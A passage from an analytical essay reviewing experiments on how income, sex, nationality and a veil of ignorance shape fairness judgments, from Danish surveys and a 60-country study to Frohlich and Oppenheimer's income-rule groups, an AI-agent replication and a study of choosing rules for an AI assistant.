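The gap between women and men was larger when people chose before knowing their role than when they already knew it, but only 36 people chose knowing their role, so the increase could be chance. On average, women transferred 1.3 units more when someone else would get the other share, while men transferred almost the same amount either way. A quarter of the women and 9% of the men chose to make the shares equal, which reduced the total they could expect by a third.

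Hörisch concludes that men wanted more equality behind the veil mainly as insurance, while women also valued it for its own sake. The evidence that men and women responded differently to the other person is borderline (p = 0.053), with only 40 women behind the veil. The abstract of the journal version, Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), published under the author's later name, omits the contrast and attributes a concern for equality to "many subjects".

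If the difference is real, women and men can disagree behind a veil even when confidence is irrelevant. In Mannheim, half of every transferred unit was lost, whereas most of the tax sessions had no such loss. Hörisch cites an earlier experiment by Andreoni and Vesterlund (2001) in which women gave more than men when giving was expensive and less when it was cheap. Women and men might therefore agree about redistribution behind a veil when little is lost in the transfer, and start to disagree as the loss grows.

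## Rich and poor: fairness views in Denmark and among unaffected judges in 60 countries

People's incomes change more often than their sex or nationality, since many people lose a job, win a promotion or fall seriously ill. Researchers can therefore follow people over time and see whether their moral views change with their incomes. Denmark suits this kind of study because its administrative records cover incomes, job losses and hospital stays. In *Social Positions and Fairness Views on Inequality* (2020, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2023), Hvidberg, Kreiner and Stantcheva linked these records to a survey of a large, representative sample of Danes of prime working age.

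### Income rank and fairness in Denmark

Respondents guessed the median income of Danes born in the same year as them, and the income that only the top 5% exceed. They did the same for people of their own sex, municipality, education and sector of work, and said how unfair they found the income differences within each group. Most knew roughly what others earned. Except at the very top and bottom, the average error for the median was within 5%. But people tended to think others earned about as much as they did, so low earners ranked themselves too high and high earners ranked themselves too low.

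*How social position shapes views of fairness* (2021) reports that the higher people thought they ranked among Danes of their own age, the less unfair they considered the income differences in that age group. The pattern was the same in the other groups.

Danes' social position influenced how strongly they objected to inequality, but high and low earners agreed about which inequalities were worst. At every income level, people thought gaps between those with the same education, or in the same sector, were more unfair than gaps between people of the same age, sex or town. This makes sense if people want a reason for unequal pay, because there are fewer reasons for a pay gap between two nurses with the same training than between a nurse and a banker who are both 45.

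Rank and fairness views could be correlated even if rank influenced nobody's views, for example because people who don't mind inequality choose better-paid careers. Hvidberg and colleagues therefore looked at events that had moved people up or down the ranking. Danes who had dropped because of events such as unemployment or a hospital stay were more likely to see inequality as unfair, and those who had won a promotion were less likely to. Illness is more convincing evidence than promotion, since people who dislike inequality might be slower to seek promotion, but hardly anyone goes to hospital because of their views on fairness. Even so, someone who falls ill or loses her job may learn that luck affects incomes more than she had realized.

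The researchers also told a random half of the respondents their true rank before asking them about fairness. People who learned they ranked lower than they had thought judged inequality more unfair, and people who learned they ranked higher judged it less unfair. Learning their rank did not change their incomes, upbringing or experience of work, so these cannot explain the change in their views.

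This experiment nearly isolates self-interest, but it also changes what respondents believe about other people's incomes. A woman who knows her own salary can overestimate her rank only if she underestimates what others earn, so learning her true rank also teaches her that more people out-earn her than she thought. She might then object to inequality more because she expects to gain from redistribution, or because incomes are distributed differently than she had believed. Researchers could separate these reasons by telling some respondents about incomes in a group they don't belong to.

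### Political views change less

Danes' political views were less closely related to their current rank than their fairness views were. Their political views also changed less after a promotion or a job loss, and when people learned their true rank. Someone who loses her job may come to think pay differences are unfair and still vote for the same party, since parties stand for many things besides redistribution.

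The link between people's fairness views and their past income rank grew weaker the further back the researchers looked, up to twenty years. Fairness views had almost no relationship with the rank of the respondent's father when the respondent was 15. Political views had a much steadier relationship with past rank.

If fairness views depend only on a person's present rank, their correlation with past rank should be

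r(view, past rank) = r(view, present rank) × r(present rank, past rank)

Fairness views correlate less with rank from further in the past, as we would expect if Danes mostly judge inequality from their present rank. For example, if fairness views correlate at 0.3 with present rank, and present rank correlates at 0.5 with rank twenty years ago, fairness views should correlate at only 0.15 with the older rank. Political views have a steadier relationship with past rank, which suggests that people form them over a longer period or earlier in life.

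If someone's view of fairness changes when she learns that her income ranks lower than she thought, that view may well disappear under impartial reasoning. The Danish survey can't show whether it would, because everyone judged a distribution that included their own income.

### Two strangers and six dollars

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) removed that personal stake by having more than 65,000 people in 60 countries each decide what two strangers would earn. Their decisions affected real pay. The study appeared in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in September 2026.

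The polling company Gallup included the experiment in its 2018 world survey, with at least 1,000 people in each country. The two strangers were workers the researchers had hired on an online platform. One was due to receive $6 and the other nothing, and the judge could leave this as it was, move some of the money or make the two equal. The researchers randomly gave each judge one of three versions.

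| Version | Who was due the $6 | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | The winner of a lottery | $6 and $0; $4.50 and $1.50; $3 and $3 |
| Merit | The more productive worker | The same |
| Costly redistribution | The winner of a lottery | $6 and $0; $3.60 and $1.20; $2 and $2 |

In the costly version, half of whatever the judge took from the winner was lost. To compare choices, the researchers divided the difference between the two workers' final pay by their combined pay. For two people, this equals the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. The result is 1 if one worker gets everything, 0.5 for the middle option and 0 if both get the same.

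In slides also titled *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) estimated that judges accepted, on average, 0.26 more inequality when it came from performance instead of luck, but only 0.05 more when redistribution was costly. Most people in this experiment cared much more about how the winner had come by the money than about the resources wasted by reducing inequality, which is the reason economists usually give for defending it.

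### From choices to principles

Each person made only one decision, so the researchers can't tell which principle any individual holds. They can estimate how common each principle is in a country, because chance decided who saw which version. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, explain the method. Let M be the share of judges who accept inequality when it comes from performance, and L the share who accept it when it comes from luck. Then

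egalitarian share = 1 − M

libertarian share = L

meritocratic share = M − L

If 70% of people accept inequality from performance and 25% accept it from luck, then 30% are egalitarians, who think both kinds are unfair. Another 25% are libertarians, who think both kinds are fair, and the remaining 45% are meritocrats, who accept inequality from performance but not from luck.

The method assumes that anyone who accepts inequality from luck would also accept it from performance. But someone might let a lottery winner keep the money and not the faster worker, because a fair lottery gives both workers the same chance and talent does not. People with this view would make the egalitarian and libertarian shares look too large and the meritocratic share too small.

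The label "libertarian" also overstates what some of these choices show. A judge who dislikes meddling in other people's pay leaves the $6 where it is and counts as a libertarian, even if she has no opinion about whether luck is a fair way to allocate money. Researchers could check for this by starting some pairs at $3 each and telling the judge that one worker had produced more. A judge who leaves that split alone too probably prefers not to interfere.

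### Norway, India and China

The table shows where six countries rank among the 60 in the 2020 slides. In the middle columns, 1st means the least inequality accepted. In the last column, 1st means the smallest difference between those two levels of accepted inequality, and so roughly the fewest meritocrats. Small differences in rank mean little, since only about 330 people saw each version in most countries.

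| Country | Inequality accepted from luck | Inequality accepted from performance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1st | 9th | 57th |
| Canada | 2nd | 42nd | 60th |
| United States | 28th | 57th | 50th |
| Bangladesh | 40th | 1st | 3rd |
| India | 58th | 36th | 1st |
| China | 60th | 58th | 2nd |

According to *Luck or merit?*, an AlphaGalileo press release about the published study, a majority in both China and India opposed redistributing gains from luck. By the formula above, that would put the libertarian share in each country above half. Norwegians shared such gains most often, but they accepted far more inequality when one worker had performed better. For that reason, Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, calls Norway meritocratic rather than egalitarian in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* An earlier comparison by the same group found about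 as many meritocrats in Norway as in the United States. The main difference was that the United States had more libertarians and fewer egalitarians.

Across all 60 countries, the share of meritocrats correlates at 0.62 with the logarithm of national income per person. Meritocracy is therefore largely a view held in rich, mostly Western countries, although academics often treat it as the normal way to justify inequality.

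None of these judges stood to gain from their decision, so personal stake can't explain why a typical Norwegian and a typical Chinese judge disagreed. The American and Chinese students who agreed about who should pay for a dam weren't deciding whether a lottery winner may keep the prize, so their agreement is compatible with this disagreement.

But the disagreement probably reflects different beliefs about the world as well as different principles. Tungodden points out that people in some cultures don't believe in luck and think everything happens for a reason. A judge who thinks the lottery winner was meant to win may agree with a Norwegian that people should get what they deserve, and disagree only about whether the winner deserved it.

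*Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) describes a later study in which more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway made similar decisions about children. Two children had done the same task, but only one had received a reward. Norwegians were far more inclined to make the rewards equal. Tungodden says that people in China accepted inequality from luck almost as readily among five-year-olds as among adults, while acceptance in Norway was close to zero. The adults had no obvious stake in how rewards were split between children they didn't know, and a five-year-old can hardly have earned a bad result, so attitudes to work don't seem to fully explain the gap between the countries.

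### Rich and poor judges in the same country

Differences between people within a country were tiny by comparison. The next table gives the 2020 estimates with 95% margins of error calculated from the standard errors. Each estimate is adjusted for the others and for country.

| Comparison | Difference in inequality accepted |
|---|---|
| Performance instead of luck | +0.259 (±0.008) |
| Rich people compared with the middle group | +0.007 (±0.012) |
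| Poor people compared with the middle group | +0.007 (±0.008) |
| Women compared with men | −0.013 (±0.008) |
| People one standard deviation older | +0.015 (±0.004) |
| Highly educated people compared with the least educated | −0.008 (±0.012) |

Rich and poor judges accepted the same amount of inequality, and so did judges with more and less education, within the margin of error. Women accepted slightly less than men. The inequality measure runs from 0 to 1, so its standard deviation can't exceed 0.5. The gap between women and men is therefore at least 0.026 standard deviations, and probably about 0.03. By comparison, European women and men differ by about 0.14 standard deviations in their support for government redistribution.

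Almås and colleagues also report that richer people within countries are more meritocratic, so income seems to be linked to people's principles even when they have nothing to gain. The estimates in the table can hide this link because they combine all three versions of the experiment. Suppose that 30% of poor people are egalitarians, 30% libertarians and 40% meritocrats, while the figures for rich people are 25%, 25% and 50%. Rich people would then accept inequality from luck less often than poor people (25% against 30%) and inequality from performance more often (75% against 70%), but averaged over these two versions, both groups would accept inequality half the time. The small differences by gender and education could hide differences in principles in the same way.

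Rich and poor people still seem to differ when they judge as unaffected parties, but more over which inequalities are fair than over how much inequality to accept. We can't calculate what share of the Danish gap this difference represents, because the Danes judged real inequality in their own society, drawing on their beliefs about its causes, while the judges in the 60-country study knew why one worker had the money. Denmark was also not one of the 60 countries.

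Beliefs about the causes of inequality do vary with income. The 60-country survey asked people whether the rich are richer than the poor because they have been more selfish in life. Richer and better-educated people agreed less. Almås and colleagues suggest that this is partly self-serving, because rich people may want to think they owe their position to merit. Opinion on this question was more divided in the United States than in Canada, and very divided in South Africa and Colombia, which are among the most unequal countries in the study. We would expect this if people with more privilege to justify try harder to justify it, although these countries differ in many other ways.

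A rich meritocrat and a poor one can agree that only performance justifies inequality and still disagree about taxes, because the rich one thinks that most high earners performed well. In *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, Harrs and Sterba (2025) found that in the United States and five European countries, believing that success reflects merit strongly predicted meritocrats' policy views, but predicted those of egalitarians and libertarians less strongly. Much of the disagreement between rich and poor about redistribution may be about facts, in which case removing their personal stake would not settle it.

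### Business students and the very rich

A worldwide survey includes few people with top incomes. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (Preuss, Reyes and colleagues, 2025) studied 271 MBA students at Cornell University, who are likely to reach that group. The researchers recruited them during compulsory classes, so the sample wasn't limited to people who like taking part in experiments. Each student redistributed $6 between two workers in three situations like those in the 60-country study.

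In their first decisions, the students left inequality of 0.43 when a coin toss had chosen the winner, compared with 0.29 in representative samples of Americans. When the winner had performed better, the students left 0.61 and the Americans 0.57, a difference that could easily be due to chance, since only about 90 students saw each situation first. When half of every transferred dollar was lost, the students accepted 0.21 more inequality, while the American public hardly reacts to such a loss.

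The standard method classifies 10% of the students as egalitarians, 23% as libertarians and 23% as meritocrats. The remaining 44% fit none of these views. Many of them took more from lucky winners than from productive ones but still let the lucky winners keep a bonus. Preuss and colleagues call these students moderates. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, also found that most of their respondents took intermediate positions. The three principles are therefore better understood as reference points than as categories that cover everyone.

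Preuss and colleagues think that elites with such views help to keep American inequality high. But the students differ from the public in more than their prospects. Most had chosen careers in private business, and they were studying a subject in which avoiding waste is close to a professional duty. About 44% were born outside the United States, and judges in many other countries accept more inequality from luck than Americans do. Nationality could therefore explain part of the difference that seems to come from class.

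Evidence on people who are already rich supports the same conclusion. Cohn and colleagues (2023), as summarized by Preuss and colleagues, found that Americans in the top 5% by income or wealth were less averse to inequality than the general population. A well-known experiment with Yale law students is weaker evidence. Fisman and colleagues reported in 2015 that these students gave more weight to their own payoff than other people did and cared more about efficiency than equality, but the students had a stake because they were dividing money between themselves and someone else. Nax and colleagues failed to replicate the result in 2021 and suspect that differences in how the experimenters ran the sessions caused it.

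These American findings are hard to reconcile with the worldwide result that richer people are more meritocratic. Meritocrats take away money that people got by luck, but the MBA students were unusually willing to let them keep it. Perhaps the moderately rich, who make up most of the rich people in an ordinary survey, differ from the top 5%, or perhaps the United States is unusual.

There is some evidence that the link between education and accepting inequality depends on the country. Barr and Miller (2019), in *The effect of education, income inequality and merit on inequality acceptance*, discuss an earlier comparison of American and Norwegian judges. In the United States, highly educated people accepted significantly more inequality than less educated people. In Norway they accepted slightly less, a difference that could be due to chance. If education taught people that inequality is fair,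 we would expect highly educated people to accept more of it in both countries. The American result may instead arise because educated Americans gain more from their country's inequality and so have more reason to approve of it.

### Principle or self-interest from earlier in life

A gap between rich and poor that remains among people with no stake could have two explanations. Rich and poor may have learned different principles from their families, schools or surroundings, regardless of what benefits them. Or they may have adopted whichever principle favored their position, and now apply it to strangers out of habit. The student who won at a laboratory task and then gave less to unlucky strangers may have done the same on a small scale.

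Class differences in views of fairness appear before people have careers of their own to defend. Almås and colleagues describe an experiment in which a representative sample of Norwegian 15-year-olds divided earnings between two strangers, one of whom had earned three times as much as the other. Teenagers whose parents were in the bottom fifth for both income and education chose an equal split significantly more often than the rest. But when they divided money between themselves and another person, they kept about as much as the others did, so the two groups differed over what is fair rather than over how much to favor themselves.

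Upbringing could explain this, or the teenagers could be siding with families like their own. If upbringing were decisive, we would expect the father's income to predict adult views too, but in Denmark it hardly did. The two findings are hard to compare directly, because the Danish measure leaves out the father's education and the Danes were judging inequality that affected them. They are compatible if people start with their parents' views and revise them as they settle into their own social position.

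Randomized trials with children show that experience can change fairness views without obviously changing anyone's interests. Cappelen and colleagues (2020) studied American three- and four-year-olds who had been randomly assigned to a full-time pre-school, to a programme that paid parents to teach them at home, or to neither. More than two years after the programme ended, children who had gone to pre-school were more egalitarian than those who had received nothing. It is hard to see how equal shares would benefit them more than the other children. A trial with young Kenyan women by Jakiela and colleagues (2015) is more ambiguous. Doing better at school seems to have made participants more meritocratic, but a meritocracy also rewards people who do well at school.

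The effect of unemployment is similarly ambiguous. Barr, Miller and Ubeda (2016) found that people who had been unemployed were less willing to recognize that others were entitled to what those others had earned in an experiment. Participants divided money between themselves and someone else, so financial interest could have influenced their choices. Being unemployed may also have taught them something about how far effort protects people.

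Self-interest does not easily explain why rich people would favour meritocracy. A rich person who wanted a principle that protected her money would do better to become a libertarian, because inherited wealth and gains from lucky investments are unfair by meritocratic standards. Meritocracy justifies her wealth only if she also believes that she performed well. If people adopted principles and beliefs together to justify their position, those who accept more inequality between strangers should also be more likely to think that the rich worked hard. In the 60-country data, people's choices for the two workers were not correlated with their beliefs about the causes of inequality. This is evidence against the idea that people adopt both to justify their position, though they may still choose convenient beliefs without changing their principles.

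Individual self-interest also doesn't easily explain the differences between countries. China, for example, has both poor people who would gain if lucky winners had to share and rich people who would lose. People may instead grow used to the inequality around them and come to see it as fair. Judges in more unequal countries did leave more inequality between the two workers, but it is unclear whether living with inequality leads people to accept it or their acceptance keeps it in place.

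The word "hardened" may be wrong for the Danish fairness views. If past self-interest had become a lasting principle, a Dane who was rich twenty years ago and is now poor should still judge fairness like a rich person. The fading link between fairness views and past income suggests that she mostly doesn't. Her political views are more likely to have hardened than her fairness views.

A better test would give the same people the two-worker task before and after their own fortunes change, either through luck, such as a large lottery win, or through a promotion, which usually rewards performance. If people's principles don't depend on their position, neither event should change how they divide money between strangers. If people justify whatever has benefited them, lottery winners should become more willing to let lucky workers keep the $6, and newly promoted people more willing to let productive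 workers keep it. Learning about the economy in general should make little difference, because the task states exactly how each worker got the money.

Researchers could also run a cheaper version by telling a random half of the judges their own income rank just before they choose between the two workers. In Denmark, learning their rank changed people's views of inequality that included them. If it also changed judges' decisions about strangers, removing a judge's financial stake would not be enough to make her ignore her position. Norway would be a good place to run both tests, since researchers there have already linked people's choices for strangers to official records of their parents' income.

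## Choosing common rules without knowing one's place: income principles and an AI assistant

Dividing $6 between two workers settles one case, but a tax system needs a rule that covers everyone for years. People might agree on such a rule before they know their place in it, then abandon it when they learn what it costs them. Experimenters have tested whether people agree and whether the agreement lasts, first with rules for dividing income and later with rules for an AI assistant.

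### Four rules for dividing income

In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) describe 98 sessions in which groups of five students had their pay divided according to a rule. The students came from universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw, and they chose the rule themselves in all but ten sessions.

Each student first read about four rules. A group could maximize the lowest income, as Rawls proposed, or maximize the average income, which is close to Harsanyi's view. It could also maximize the average while either guaranteeing everyone a minimum income or capping the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. A group that wanted a minimum or a cap had to specify the amount. Groups could also propose their own rules.

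In the basic version, students ranked the rules, passed a test on them and practised alone. They chose a rule in four situations, drew a slip from a bag to learn their income, and earned $1 for every $10,000 of it. The group then talked for about 25 minutes on average, knowing that another random draw would decide each person's income. A rule needed unanimous support in a secret ballot. If a group couldn't agree, the experimenters picked an income distribution at random.

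The table shows the sample problem from the students' booklet. The averages use the experiment's class sizes as reported by Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, with half of the people in the middle class and 10% in the lowest.

| Distribution | Lowest income | Highest income | Average | Rules that select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $32,000 | $20,750 | Highest average; minimum of $12,000 or less |
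| 2 | $13,000 | $28,000 | $19,150 | Cap of $15,000 on the difference |
| 3 | $14,000 | $31,000 | $19,850 | Minimum of $13,000 or $14,000 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $21,000 | $18,050 | Highest minimum; minimum of $15,000 |

Of the 83 groups that needed unanimity, 76 reached it. The seven failures were all in Warsaw, where the experimenters had mistakenly ended the discussion after five minutes. In total, 81 groups chose a rule, including a few that decided by majority vote. Of these, 63 chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum, ten chose the highest average alone, and only one chose to maximize the lowest income.

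Researchers have repeated the experiment elsewhere. Bond and Park (1991), for example, ran a version in Korea and the United States. *Justice, What Money Can Buy*, by Teng, Wang and Yang, reviews these and other veil-of-ignorance experiments and concludes that, overall, they don't support maximizing the lowest income.

### Agreeing on a minimum but not on its level

The winning rule covers a wide range of policies. In the sample problem, a minimum of $12,000 leads to the same distribution as maximizing the average, while a minimum of $15,000 leads to the same distribution as maximizing the lowest income. Two groups could therefore choose the same rule and still disagree about the distribution, one agreeing with Harsanyi and the other with Rawls.

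| Location | Groups | Average minimum | Median minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 10 | $11,272 | $10,500 |
| Manitoba | 13 | $10,269 | $10,500 |
| Maryland | 29 | $10,983 | $11,850 |
| Warsaw | 9 | $19,733 | $21,600 |

Polish groups set the minimum about 80% higher than North American groups, a difference far too large to be chance even with only nine Polish groups. Individual groups' minimums ranged from $2,000 to $24,000. Frohlich and Oppenheimer also asked students whether they agreed with statements such as "Relative equality of wealth is a good thing." A group's average support for redistribution accounted for 44% of the variation in the minimum, and support and location together accounted for 57%.

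Frohlich and Oppenheimer see the level of the minimum as a matter for bargaining. In their view, Americans and Chinese could agree that everyone needs a minimum and reasonably disagree about the amount, because their countries differ in wealth. This may also explain part of the Polish result, since students in communist Poland had little reason to think of $10,000 as a poverty line. But groups that favoured redistribution set higher minimums within North America too (a correlation of 0.53). These students lived in similar economies, so their disagreement was probably about values.

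So the gap between Poles and North Americans persisted behind the veil. We can't calculate what share of it the veil removed, because no group chose a minimum after learning its members' places. Still, political disputes about safety nets are usually about how generous they should be, and the students did not agree on that.

### Whether background predicted the rule

Frohlich and Oppenheimer found that the students' backgrounds did not predict which rule a group chose. They take this as a sign that the students reasoned impartially.

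The test was too weak to show that. In the basic version of the experiment, 14 North American and nine Polish groups chose the guaranteed minimum. The three groups that capped the difference or maximized the average without a minimum were all Polish. That pattern could be due to chance, but with so few groups, the test could have detected only a very strong effect of nationality. Averaging the backgrounds of five students also hides much of the variation between individuals. Frohlich and Oppenheimer mention that several socioeconomic characteristics did correlate with which rule individual students preferred.

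Some students also brought their real prospects into the discussion. One said he wouldn't expect an average income because he planned to be making "a hell of a lot of money" after fifty.

### How much the discussion changed

After reading only a short description of the rules, 57% of the students ranked the guaranteed minimum first. The share was about the same just before the discussion and rose to 70% after the group had made its choice. But every member personally preferred the winning rule in only 20 of the 76 unanimous groups, so most of the unanimous votes were compromises.

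Groups could compromise more easily on the guaranteed minimum than on the other popular rule, the highest average, because only the minimum had a level they could adjust. A student who wanted the highest average could accept a low minimum, and one who worried about the poor could hold out for a high one.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer attribute the rise from 57% to 70% to impartial reasoning in the discussion. As evidence, they point to ten groups on which the experimenters imposed a minimum of $9,900 without discussion. In those groups, the number of students who ranked the guaranteed minimum first did not change. But pressure to conform would also explain this result, because students who never discussed the rules had no majority to join. The comparison shows that discussion mattered, but not whether students changed their rankings because of good arguments or because they wanted to agree with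 the others.

Deck and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI agents, which read the instructions, discussed the rules in turn and voted. Of 33 groups of agents, 29 chose the guaranteed minimum, compared with 23 of 34 human groups. They conclude that AI groups agree more than human groups. However, seven of the human groups reached no agreement, and these appear to be the seven that ran out of time in Warsaw. Among groups that did agree, 29 of 30 agent groups and 23 of 27 student groups chose the guaranteed minimum, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

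The choice of AI model and language mattered more. Deck and colleagues found that 14 of 33 groups of Chinese models chose to maximize the lowest income, compared with four of 33 groups of American models. When the agents worked in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with four of 34 in English. These differences remained even though everyone's place was hidden. They must come from training and wording, because the agents' payoffs were only symbolic.

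### Making poverty more costly

Rawls's argument for protecting the worst-off depends on outcomes that people could not accept, but a poor result in a laboratory usually costs participants a few dollars. Teng and colleagues tried to make poor results matter more. They started from Hörisch's veil experiment, in which half of every transfer between the two roles is lost. Participants could choose divisions ranging from 240 and 0 to 80 and 80, or a few worse ones that hardly anyone chose.

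Participants then earned 30 units for each on-screen slider they moved to its exact midpoint within two minutes. In the main version, anyone whose share was at least 75 saw a numerical scale that made the task much easier. Both players saw the scale only when the division was equal.

A clear majority chose the equal division. Teng and colleagues put the share who did so in Hörisch's experiment, which had no sliders, at about 14%. Rawls would expect this reversal if losing the means to succeed is worse than losing money.

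Yet people who cared only about average earnings could have made the same choice. If a participant completes w sliders with the scale and v without it, her expected earnings are

240 and 0: 120 + 15(w + v)

80 and 80: 80 + 30w

The equal division pays more on average if w − v is greater than 8/3, which means completing at least three more sliders with the scale than without it. For anyone who needed the scale that much, Rawls's rule and Harsanyi's led to the same division, so the experiment can't show which rule people followed.

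When Teng and colleagues lowered the cost of being poor, more than a third of participants still chose the equal division. A person maximizing expected earnings would then have accepted more inequality, so this choice is better evidence of special concern for the lowest place, though strong caution could also explain it.

Knowing one's place can even help the worst-off. Teng and colleagues describe an experiment by Herne and Suojanen (2004) in which failing to agree unanimously was very costly. About 60% of participants who knew their positions followed the rule of maximizing the lowest income, but few did behind a veil of ignorance. The poorest members may have done well because they could block any other rule.

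### Living under the rule

Frohlich and Oppenheimer had 28 groups in Maryland work for their income to see whether a rule lasts once people know their places. In each of three rounds, the students corrected spelling mistakes in passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, and those who earned more paid taxes to bring everyone else up to the minimum. Eighteen groups had chosen their rule before they knew what the work would be, and the experimenters had imposed a rule on the other ten.

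Support for the guaranteed minimum hardly changed. In the groups working under that rule, 68 of 105 students ranked it first before the work and 66 did afterwards. Taxpayers were as satisfied with their group's rule at the end as at the beginning, and people who received transfers were slightly more satisfied.

Receiving transfers did not seem to make people lazy. In groups that had chosen their own rule, recipients corrected 3.7 mistakes on average in the first round and 5.4 in the last. Recipients under an imposed rule did not improve. Frohlich and Oppenheimer think that recipients improved because they had taken part in the decision, though a friendly discussion beforehand could also have raised morale.

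These students had little reason to rebel, because the minimum cost them little. At the experiment's exchange rate, $9,900 a year was worth $1.19 per round. Supporting a student who found no mistakes would therefore cost the other four a combined $1.19, while a student who corrected eight mistakes earned $7. When the sacrifice was much larger, as for the passengers in Bruno and colleagues' study of self-driving cars, most people did not support the rule that would kill them.

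### An AI assistant for harvesting trees

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues asked people to choose a rule for an AI assistant rather than a tax. They recruited 2,508 people in Britain for five online studies and analysed the responses of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

Participants harvested trees in a game with an AI assistant and three other players, who were actually computer programs. Two of the four fields had many trees and two had few, and each player was randomly assigned one. Each participant chose whether the assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible by working in the dense fields. Only some participants knew their own field when they chose.

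In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times as high among people who didn't know their field as among those who did. The two largest studies, with about 890 people each, found odds ratios of 2.6 and 2.2. If half of the people who knew their field chose to help the disadvantaged, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% of those who didn't know theirs made the same choice.

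The proportions are less certain. *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023) includes a chart in which almost 75% of people behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged, compared with almost 25% of those who knew their field. But in the chart's description, the second bar is also about half as high as the first, which would put it nearer 37%. Even 37% is surprisingly low, because each rule favoured two of the four fields. If everyone who knew their field had chosen the rule that paid them more, about half would have chosen each.

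Even with a 75% majority, two randomly chosen people would disagree about 38% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), compared with 50% if opinion were evenly split. If the figure for people who knew their field really was 25%, they would have disagreed just as often, so the veil would have changed which rule was popular without increasing agreement.

### Caution, politics or fairness

Weidinger and colleagues examined why people behind the veil chose as they did. In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% of the variation in their choices, and political orientation for between 1.0% and 2.5%, depending on the question. The later studies showed a similar pattern. People on the left and right therefore seem to have disagreed little about the assistant, at least among British people who take online surveys. In *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (Nautilus, 2023), Weidinger and her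 colleague Iason Gabriel describe the research as a proof of concept.

Whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that thinking about fairness drove the choices more than caution did. But participants explained their choices after making them and seeing the result of the harvest. Anyone who has just helped the disadvantaged can easily call that fair, whatever their original motive. A risk questionnaire measures general attitudes, so it could hardly match a particular choice as closely as an explanation of that choice.

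The fourth study gives another reason for doubt. Its participants knew that the other players were computer programs, which can't benefit from extra trees, yet hiding the field still made people more likely to help the disadvantaged. Caution can explain this, because the participant might be the one with the poor field, but concern for other people can't. Habit may also explain it, since some people applied ideas of fairness even to the programs.

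In the fifth study, the rules were labelled "Principle A" and "Principle B", and participants saw only charts of their effects. The veil then had no detectable effect on which rule people chose. The analysis included 196 people, so it could have missed a moderate effect, but the first study had found a large one with 209. The word "disadvantaged" may have influenced some of the earlier choices.

### Keeping the choice when it stops paying

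After the harvest, Weidinger and colleagues gave each participant a new, randomly chosen field and asked which rule they would want next time. The interesting cases are people who had benefited from their first choice but would now do better under the other rule. In the second study, these participants answered as follows.

| First choice | Kept it, field hidden at first | Kept it, field known at first |
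|---|---|---|
| Help the disadvantaged | 66% | 30% |
| Collect the most trees | 29% | 33% |

People who had chosen behind the veil to help the disadvantaged mostly kept that choice. But most people who had chosen the largest harvest gave it up, and for them the veil made no difference. Choosing impartially was therefore not enough to make people keep a rule. In the fourth and fifth studies, the overall difference between people who had chosen with and without the veil could have been due to chance.

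The gap between 66% and 30% may also exaggerate the effect of the veil. Many participants who knew they had a poor field and chose to help the disadvantaged were helping themselves, so they would switch when they got a rich field. Those who chose the rule behind the veil didn't know which field they had, so they probably included more people who already believed in it. This difference could produce much of the gap even if the veil strengthened nobody's commitment. The second choice was also hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by keeping the old rule.

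### Why the two experiments favoured different rules

Only one of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's 81 groups chose to maximize the lowest income, but in Weidinger and colleagues' harvesting game most people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off. This is partly because the game offered only the two extremes, without the compromise the students favoured. But that can't be the whole explanation, since the students preferred the highest average to the highest minimum even when neither was their first choice.

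The assistant also took nothing from anyone. It added trees to some fields, while the students were discussing taxes on people who might have worked for their money, and many of them worried about incentives. Fields were purely a matter of luck, so the egalitarians and meritocrats of the 60-country study, who disagree about rewarding performance, could both want to help a player who drew a poor one. People's choices can also depend on the role in which they choose. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, report that people choose differently behind a veil than as a planner for others.

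The size of the group can also affect which rule people choose. One of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups agreed to share everything equally, because five people in a room could trust one another to work hard. One member added that he would never agree to it with fifty million people.

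## Whether a view that comes from social position is a mistake

Hiding people's positions often changed what they called fair, but this doesn't show that their new answers were better, since tiredness also changes answers. In the Texas lawsuit, at least, position clearly led people into error. Plaintiffs expected a much larger award from the judge than defendants did, and there was only one award, so at least one side was wrong.

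Nobody can look up the right answer to a question about fairness in the same way. But the experimenters had asked what a neutral third party would consider fair. If participants' answers depended on the side they were randomly assigned, the participants weren't describing a neutral party's view, and they failed by a standard they accepted themselves. People can make that kind of mistake whether or not there are objective moral truths.

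### The argument from contingent origins

Moral realists, who think that moral questions have objectively correct answers, need to explain why people disagree so much, and one of their standard explanations is partiality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, a realist may attribute disputes over the distribution of wealth to individual and class interests rather than to principled disagreement about justice. John Doris and Alexandra Plakias call such accounts "defusing explanations". If people disagree only because each side is protecting its own advantage, their disagreement is no evidence that the question lacks a correct answer, and removing the partiality should bring them closer to that answer.

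The political philosopher G. A. Cohen developed a more general argument from his own case. He grew up in a communist family in the working-class Jewish part of Montreal and remained a committed egalitarian. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, Cohen (2000) admits that he might have learned milder views, on equally good grounds, if his family had lived in the upper-middle-class Jewish part of the city. He compares his case to that of identical twins separated at birth, one raised Presbyterian and the other Catholic. When they meet, each already knows the other's arguments and how to answer them, but they realize that each would almost certainly hold the other's faith if they had swapped homes.

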